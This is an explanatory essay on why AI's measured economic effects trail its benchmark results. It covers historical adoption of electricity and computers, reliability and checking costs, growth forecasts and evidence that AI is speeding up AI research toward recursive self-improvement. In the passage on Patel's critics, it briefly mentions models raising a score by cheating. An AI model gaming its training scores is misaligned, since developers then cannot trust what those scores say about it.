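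Damron's study followed factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Those that switched to electricity became more productive than those that didn't, so factories that had not yet switched accounted for much of the delay in productivity gains. Factories with water power were less likely to switch than those with steam, perhaps because their owners had already paid for dams and wheels. Corporations were more likely to switch than partnerships or individual owners, who may have found it harder to raise money. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made a factory more likely to switch, but only within about 30 kilometres.

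This differs from the J-curve, in which adopters become less productive at first, though Damron's comparison could still miss a brief dip after each switch. If AI follows the North Carolina pattern, national productivity will rise mainly as more firms adopt it, whereas under the J-curve, firms that have already adopted it should also improve with practice. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) gives some evidence that users learn, since people who have used Claude for longer try more valuable tasks and succeed more often. But the people who found Claude useful from the start may also have been the most likely to keep using it.

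Computers were also slow to raise measured productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes three explanations economists gave: the statistics were wrong, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the change would take decades. David preferred the third but warned that productivity might not catch up, because firms can spend heavily on methods they later abandon.

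### How a job differs from a test

An AI system taking a test receives the information it needs and a mark for its answer, but in a job it often receives neither. An AI agent negotiating with a supplier won't know that its company and the supplier nearly went to court last year unless someone wrote it down. An experienced employee would know, and would also notice when the instructions no longer made sense.

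Long jobs also require more reliability than short ones. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Agents can do better if they notice and fix their mistakes. Software often comes with automatic tests that help them do this, which may be one reason programmers adopted agents early.

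Anthropic (2026) studied how Claude performed in real use in November 2025. Claude's success rate fell as the work became more complex, and accounting for failures roughly halved Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on productivity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. The success rates are approximate because the researchers had Claude answer questions about its own conversations. Newer models probably fail less often.

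The time people need to check AI's work can matter more than how often the AI fails. Suppose a person takes an hour to write a report, AI drafts one almost instantly, and the person has to rewrite one draft in five from scratch.

| Time to check each draft | Average time for rewriting | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 27 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 12 minutes | 57 minutes | 3 minutes |

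With 45-minute checks, cutting the failure rate to one in 20 would still save only 12 minutes per report.

Someone also has to take responsibility for mistakes that nobody notices. If one set of accounts in 500 contains an error that costs $100,000, the expected cost is $200 per set, which may be more than AI saves. Better models would reduce that cost. But if the law requires a qualified person to approve the accounts, that person may still have to spend time on them, even when the model makes fewer mistakes than they do.

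People who agree about future test scores can disagree about what those scores will mean. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

### What the statistics miss

GDP counts most services at the price people pay, so it misses much of the value of free ones. If a tenant uses a free chatbot to write a letter to a landlord instead of paying a lawyer $200, the tenant gets the letter and keeps the money, but GDP initially falls by $200. It recovers if the tenant spends the money on something else and the lawyer finds other work.

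Statisticians can also mistake quality improvements for inflation. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If a program costs 10% more because it does more, treating the increase as inflation understates output. But software is only about 2% of GDP, so missing a 5% annual improvement in its quality would understate GDP growth by only about 0.1 percentage points.

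Free services would have to be worth much more to explain a large gap. To hide one percentage point of annual growth, their uncounted value would have to rise by about $340 billion each year, or roughly $1,000 per American. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier work by Syverson, which found that uncounted benefits from digital goods were probably too small to explain the productivity slowdown before AI. Free chatbots also can't explain why most executives see no effect on sales per employee in their own firms.

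GDP may never fully measure some of AI's benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that if AI speeds up medical research, the resulting longer and healthier lives could matter more than AI's effect on economic growth.

### Scarce and expensive computing

AI developers divide their computing power among research, training new models and serving customers, so a shortage can limit how much customers use AI. The cost of computing can also make it cheaper to employ a person for work that AI can do. If an agent needs $300 of computing for a job that an employee does for $100, the firm will keep the employee. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* shows that when computing power is limited, people can keep doing work that AI could automate if the computing cost is high enough.

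That cost could fall quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If computing prices stayed the same and developers passed on the full saving, the $300 job would cost $100 after one year and about $33 after two. Higher prices for memory and other equipment could offset part of the saving.

Computing costs probably explain little of AI's weak effect on national productivity so far. They matter most to firms that run many agents, and most firms could use AI far more without spending much. A $20 monthly subscription is less than an hour's pay for many office workers. The shortage of computing power would matter more if millions of people began using agents as heavily as programmers do.

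### Which causes will pass?

| Cause | If models stopped improving | If models keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI doesn't speed up | A lasting limit | The limit rises, fastest when little human work is left |
| Reorganisation | A delay, then a catch-up | A catch-up, though firms may have to reorganise again |
| Missing context and unreliability | Mostly lasting, though users would learn | Shrinks |
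| Time spent checking | Mostly lasting | Shrinks where people can trust or test the results |
| Legal responsibility | Lasts until laws or insurance change | Shrinks more slowly than the number of errors |
| Benefits missing from GDP | A lasting gap in the statistics | Could grow |
| Scarce computing | Eases as data centres open | Eases if efficiency grows faster than use |

Bottlenecks are the most important long-term limit on this list, but they can't be the main reason output has risen so little so far. Americans use AI in 6.3% of their working hours. Even if it did all the work in those hours instantly, and people spent the freed time on equally valuable work, output would be only about 7% higher. The actual savings are much smaller, so limited use and modest savings explain most of the weak effect. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) likewise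 says a minimal national effect is unsurprising while adoption is low.

The most likely explanations for the low level of use are that firms have to reorganise work around AI and that models are unreliable. Better models would help with both, because a more reliable agent requires fewer changes to how people work. Firms could also gain more from existing models. Furman argues that they use only a small fraction of what these models can do.

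### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

AI has spread much faster than electricity by most measures. Electricity supplied less than 10% of the power in American factories in 1900, about 18 years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York. It took another 19 years to pass 50%. Workers were using generative AI for 6.3% of their working hours less than four years after ChatGPT's launch.

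| Technology | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in US factories | Under 10% of power in 1900 | Just over 50% in 1919, nearly 80% in 1929 |
| Electricity in North Carolina textile mills | 5% of mills in 1905 | 83% in 1926 |
| Computers | Solow's complaint in 1987, about 20 years into the computer age | Faster productivity growth in the late 1990s |
| Generative AI at work | 4.1% of US working hours in 2024 | 6.3% by mid-2026 |

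The share of working hours that involve AI has been growing by about 28% a year, compared with about 9% a year for electricity's share of factory power between 1900 and 1919. At that rate, AI's share would reach half of all hours in a little over eight years, but growth will probably slow before then because many jobs include little work that generative AI can help with.

Firms adopting AI also face fewer of the barriers that Damron found in North Carolina. A firm can start with a subscription instead of raising money for new machinery. It already has computers and an internet connection, so it needn't wait for the equivalent of a power grid. AI can also help with its own adoption, for example by rewriting old software so that agents can use it.

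Fast adoption doesn't guarantee faster economic growth. Income per person in the US has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones finds no lasting change in that rate after electricity, computers or the internet. Each technology may have kept growth going as the gains from older ones ran out. Jones still thinks AI could raise the rate, because it might eventually take over the thinking that those technologies left to people.

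AI's early adoption may also have been fast because it began with the easiest uses. Factories could install electric lights without moving any machines, and an office worker can ask a chatbot to improve an email without changing anyone else's job. Letting agents handle purchasing or customer complaints from start to finish is more like rebuilding the factory, because the firm has to decide what the agents may do, who checks them and what its staff will do instead.

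## What does the gap imply for when transformative AI will arrive?

If companies take years to reorganise around AI agents, transformative AI arrives later under some definitions but not others. Some people say it arrives when the economy starts growing much faster than it has in living memory. Others say it arrives when AI can do most of what people can do, even if few firms use it. Weak productivity figures are direct evidence against an early date under the growth definition, but under the ability definition they matter only as a clue to what AI still can't do.

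AI can pass a famous milestone without changing the economy much. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how the popular version of the Turing test, passing for a person in conversation, seemed out of reach for decades. Then AI passed it, and "not much about the world changed".

### What would rapid progress do to growth?

A survey by Karger and colleagues shows how far apart the two definitions can be. They asked people to imagine very capable AI and then forecast economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it.

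The three scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

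Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%. The survey closed before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the same people might now give the rapid scenario a higher probability.

| Median forecast of yearly US growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
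|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The expected 2.5% growth is about half a point above typical official and private forecasts. The rapid scenario would meet most ability-based definitions of transformative AI by 2030, yet economists expect growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s under that scenario. An economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5% growth, in 20 years at 3.5%, and in 13 years at the AI experts' 5.3%. Even that last rate, though fast for a rich country, has precedents in poorer ones.

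Economists do expect large changes in employment in that scenario. They forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall to AI, equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs.

A rough calculation shows how little their growth forecasts depend on their forecasts of AI. If growth is 3.3% with rapid progress, which has a 14% chance, and 2.5% overall, then growth without rapid progress must be about 2.4%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% gives

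$$0.5 \times 3.3 + 0.5 \times 2.4 \approx 2.8$$

so a dramatic change of mind about AI would add only about 0.3 points to expected growth. (The survey reports medians, which don't combine exactly like this.)

That fits the survey's main finding, that experts disagree about the long run mostly because they expect very capable AI to affect the economy differently. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about whether such AI will arrive. If the survey is right, more evidence of rising test scores won't make the growth forecasts converge.

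### Did the forecasters stay too close to the past?

Karger and colleagues gave respondents historical data with each question. People tend to adjust too little from a number they have just seen, and a forecast of 15% growth looks absurd beside decades of figures between 0% and 5%. The effect could be strongest in the rapid scenario. That scenario has no precedent, so the historical figures were the most concrete numbers respondents had.

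Some respondents forecast growth far outside the historical range. When Karger and colleagues pooled the AI experts' forecasts for the rapid scenario, the top tenth reached 10% growth, the highest value the analysis allowed. The superforecasters' median was close to the economists', but the superforecasters gave more weight to growth above 10%. Economists also had reasons to forecast growth close to past rates, including an ageing population, slow adoption and shortages of infrastructure. US incomes grew steadily through earlier waves of technology, so the past may be a good guide. Giving the historical data to only half of the respondents would show how much it influenced their forecasts.

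### How growth could explode

Some economic models predict far faster growth than any group in the survey expected. Karger and colleagues describe a 2023 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models where AI automates both production and research. They also cite a 2024 paper in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

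The models start from the fact that machines normally need workers. In a standard textbook formula,

$$Y = A \times K^{1/3} \times L^{2/3}$$

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. Doubling *K* alone raises output by only 26%, because the same number of people have to run twice as many machines. If AI can do the workers' jobs, though, a country can build more "workers" as well. Doubling both *K* and *L* doubles output, some of the extra output pays for more machines, and growth no longer has to wait for the population.

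Automated research adds a second loop. A richer economy can run more AI researchers, who improve *A*, which makes the economy richer still. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. Suppose output takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before:

$$20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + \dots = 40$$

In the model, output would become infinite after 40 years, so the model has to fail before then. Land, energy, raw materials or regulation would eventually slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such limits as a major source of uncertainty.

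The models assume that AI replaces labour almost everywhere, whereas in the survey's rapid scenario AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, and the scenario doesn't specify how many firms use it. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, that tenth can become a bottleneck. Much of the gap between 3.5% growth and explosive growth therefore depends on the last few tasks, and there is almost no evidence about them.

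### The case that AI still lacks essential abilities

One explanation for why AI earns and produces less than its test scores suggest is that it can't yet do most jobs. If so, transformative AI is further away than those scores suggest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was among the best-known supporters of this view in 2025. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has spent a year and a half arguing that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

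The argument is strongest as a comparison between AI and a new employee. A firm that hires an accountant doesn't need to redesign its offices or wait for a decade of management research. The accountant asks questions, makes mistakes, remembers the corrections and becomes useful within months. If a company could rent an AI system that learned the job equally well for a quarter of the salary, its competitors would soon have to do the same. Firms have not replaced their accountants this way, which suggests no such system exists.

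This view also explains why AI has succeeded first in programming and mathematics, where it needs to learn less from working with a particular employer. Patel points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos.

However, we can't tell from an ability AI lacks today how long developers will take to add it. In 2024 AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 it solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Small economic effects are good evidence that AI couldn't do most office jobs in 2026, but much weaker evidence that it won't be able to in 2030.

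### The case that AI research speeds up first

AI could also become very good at AI research while remaining poor at most other work, and that research could then produce AI that can do the rest. National statistics would barely change until late in the process. Suppose 10,000 AI researchers each produce $1 million of value a year, for a total of $10 billion, or about 0.03% of US output. Doubling their productivity could halve the time until transformative AI while adding about 0.03% to GDP.

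AI companies also face few of the delays that slow other firms. They don't have to buy AI from an outside supplier, and their staff understand it. Their work is mostly on computers, and a researcher who wants to try a new agent can often do so the same day.

Patel adopted this position in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

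Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. AI has succeeded there by drawing on wide knowledge and persistently trying combinations of known ideas on problems whose answers it can check. He argues that AI research rewards this approach even more than mathematics does. A long list of proved conjectures may not satisfy mathematicians, who want understanding, but an AI company will welcome any change that makes training cheaper, even if no one knows why it works.

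Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that the hard part is turning a vague goal, such as good judgment, into a score that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel replied that developers already have useful scores, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and could add others, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that better learning methods usually help with many kinds of work. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation.

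Patel still says current models are worse than people at almost everything, but he has changed his estimate of how fast AI-assisted research will supply the missing abilities. He imagines a single year with as much progress as the years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. So weak economic effects can be evidence that models lack important abilities without being evidence that transformative AI is far off.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

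AI companies have published more about this in the past few months than ever before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day worked by its research staff. Attendance fell at help sessions for researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

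The same report warns that research as a whole will probably speed up by less than these figures. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power by then.

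OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could handle at that level of success roughly doubled or more in seven months. But researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so better choices could explain part of the rise. Performance ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

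An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks can still save researchers a lot of time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and instructing the agent and checking its result takes ten minutes. On average the agent saves 83 minutes of work, for a net gain of 73 minutes. If instructing and checking takes an hour and a half instead, the researcher loses about seven minutes per task. How much agents speed up research therefore depends on how easily people can tell good results from bad ones. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

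OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents would have to make the remaining 60% about 1.7 times as productive to make up for the loss. The question was hypothetical, though, and programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

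### Anthropic's results and Google's

The most direct evidence of faster progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation with access to company data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version.

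Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI alone produced a speed-up of about 1.7 times on the main estimate and 1.3 times on the 1.4 estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. But there was no comparison group without AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

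Anthropic's own figures are easier to compare with METR's lower estimate. It says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. If that 26% had needed no human time at all, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

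A larger speed-up would have to come from AI's help with the other 74%, from further progress after August, or from AI doing experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. The 26% figure is uncertain because it is based partly on ratings supplied by Claude.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited one unusually good result to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News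 International. The company may have changed quickly, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing a different kind of progress from the one in the October report.

These results can all be true. Anthropic may use agents more effectively than Google does, which would fit METR's lower estimate when other companies' models are included. AI may also have sped up work on well-defined tasks without yet speeding up decisions about which research to pursue. The evidence doesn't support the claim that AI has doubled the pace of AI research everywhere.

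### How far can the trend be extended?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lorica and Mowshowitz both report that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

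In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such extrapolations rely too heavily on benchmarks. The best models' general benchmark scores in September 2026 imply that AI should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his estimate from OpenAI's real research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). When he instead uses the scores of the models each company was running, the gap shrinks but remains large, at 33 and 41 times.

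The 12-minute figure may understate the agents' ability. On real work, an agent can fail a short task because the instructions were vague or the task was impossible, and neither problem goes away as models improve. Such failures lower the time horizon at 80% success far more than the one at 50%, which is why the same agents could complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Still, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a time horizon measured on clean test tasks as the length of research project that AI can do alone.

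Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that research could keep speeding up without much more computing power. He discusses this with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. They mainly disagree about whether better AI software alone can lead to a long series of further improvements while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed.

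Two invented cases show why that matters. Suppose AI's first tenfold gain in efficiency takes 12 months. The better AI can do more research, but the easy discoveries have gone, so the next tenfold gain could take more or less time:

| | First tenfold gain | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI outweighs harder problems | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 22.5 months |
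| Harder problems outweigh better AI | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months | 97.5 months |

The first year is the same in both cases, so we can't use a doubling in the pace of research to tell which one we are in. Experiments also need chips, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that software improvements alone will lead to extreme superintelligence within about three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. Patel notes that both men consider the possibility serious enough that society needs a plan for it.

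### The case that spread sets the pace

A third view is that models won't change the economy quickly, however good they get, because firms, laws and infrastructure change slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-known version of this argument. Many of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey seem to agree, since they expect only modest extra growth even from AI that surpasses people at most tasks.

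Even with a perfect AI engineer, someone has to choose a site for a new power station, get permission, order turbines and wait for builders. A new drug has to go through trials that last as long as the disease takes to develop. Hospitals, courts and schools can also decide to keep people in charge after AI has become better at the work, and voters may insist on it.

In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. Steam engines supplied more power, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and none of these changes alone explains the acceleration in growth. On this view, very intelligent AI is one necessary part of a much larger change.

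Past technologies spread only once people had learned how to use them, but sufficiently capable AI could do some of the reorganising itself. New firms that start with AI agents wouldn't have old procedures to replace. If such firms produced 1% of output, their share would reach 64% in 12 years by doubling every two years, or in six years by doubling every year. Slow adoption could therefore delay faster growth by a few years to several decades.

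The gap implies little delay to transformative AI if the term is defined by what AI can do, because AI companies can improve their models while others are still deciding how to use them. A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect AI to outperform most experts by 2030 and GDP growth to stay below 4% for years afterwards.

### How much should weak growth change anyone's mind?

GDP figures are weak evidence about AI's ability, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Someone might think it equally likely that AI will match experts in every field by 2030 (the short view) and that it will take much longer (the long view). Nearly everyone expected AI to have no large effect on GDP by 2026, so this person might have given that outcome a 90% chance if the short view is right and a 98% chance if the long view is right. Seeing that outcome would then lower their probability for the short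 view only from 50% to about 48%.

Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

$$1 \times \frac{0.90}{0.98} \approx 0.92$$

Odds of 0.92 to 1 equal a probability of 48%. The lack of a large GDP effect therefore lowers the probability of short timelines by only two percentage points, even though it looks like strong evidence for long ones.

The fast growth of AI companies' revenue does more. Suppose growth this fast was 60% likely on the short view and 30% likely on the long one:

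$$0.92 \times \frac{0.60}{0.30} \approx 1.84$$

The probability of the short view is now 65%. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters here. Even *AI 2027* forecast lower sales than the leading company achieved, so perhaps both should be much smaller, but 20% and 10% would give the same answer.

Other reasonable numbers give quite different results:

| Assumption | Short view after the GDP evidence | After the revenue evidence too |
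|---|---|---|
| As above | 48% | 65% |
| No large GDP effect was only 40% likely on the short view | 29% | 45% |
| Fast revenue growth was 50% likely on the long view | 48% | 52% |

The second row applies to people who predicted a visible boom by 2026, and they should now be much less confident. Predictions of a boom in 2029 have hardly been tested. The third row applies to anyone who thinks coding agents could sell very well without leading to more general abilities.

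The calculation also assumes that the GDP and revenue evidence are independent once we know which view is right. Adding METR's result would make that assumption harder to defend, because coding agents have driven both the revenue growth and the faster research. Multiplying in both the revenue evidence and METR's result at full weight would count part of the coding agents' success twice.

### What would separate the three views?

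National economic growth will be one of the last indicators to help distinguish between the three views, because all of them allow it to stay low for several years. Their predictions for other indicators could differ sooner.

| Indicator | If AI lacks essential abilities | If AI research speeds up first | If spread sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on real research tasks that take days | Stays low | Rises quickly | Could rise quickly |
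| Progress beyond what extra computing power explains | Fades | Speeds up at several companies | Could go either way |
| Learning an unfamiliar job or game | Improves slowly | Improves suddenly after research speeds up | Could go either way |
| Output at firms that have rebuilt their work around AI | Rises little | Rises little until better models arrive | Rises a lot, but few firms do it |
| Time between a useful new ability and its wide use | Short | Short inside AI companies | Long everywhere else |

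The fourth indicator, how much the most thoroughly reorganised firms gain from AI, deserves more attention than it gets. If these firms still gain little, the slow spread of AI can't be the main problem, and missing abilities become a better explanation. Large gains would suggest that slow spread is the main problem. A fair test would compare these firms with similar ones that haven't reorganised, since the best-run companies may adopt AI first.

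Revenue, and particularly its source, could also help distinguish the three views. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. He asked whether Anthropic could keep growing about tenfold a year once it made up most of the total. Anthropic now does make up most of it, but OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales grew about 4.5-fold in the first ten months of 2026, or roughly sixfold at an annual rate, which is faster than in 2025 but slower than early in 2026. Continued growth from programmers alone would fit all three views, but large sales in work such as accounting or customer service would be evidence against the view that missing abilities explain the gap.

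Researchers will need to compare companies' reports on AI research over the same period and with the same measures, because OpenAI's success rates, the share of Anthropic's work led by Claude and Google's index of model ability measure different things. The most informative figure would be how much faster models improve for a given amount of computing power, with an outside group free to publish the evidence.

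Erdil and Kokotajlo have made predictions that people can check within about a year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If Erdil is right and Kokotajlo is wrong, AI will have become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks without the explosion in research that Kokotajlo expects.
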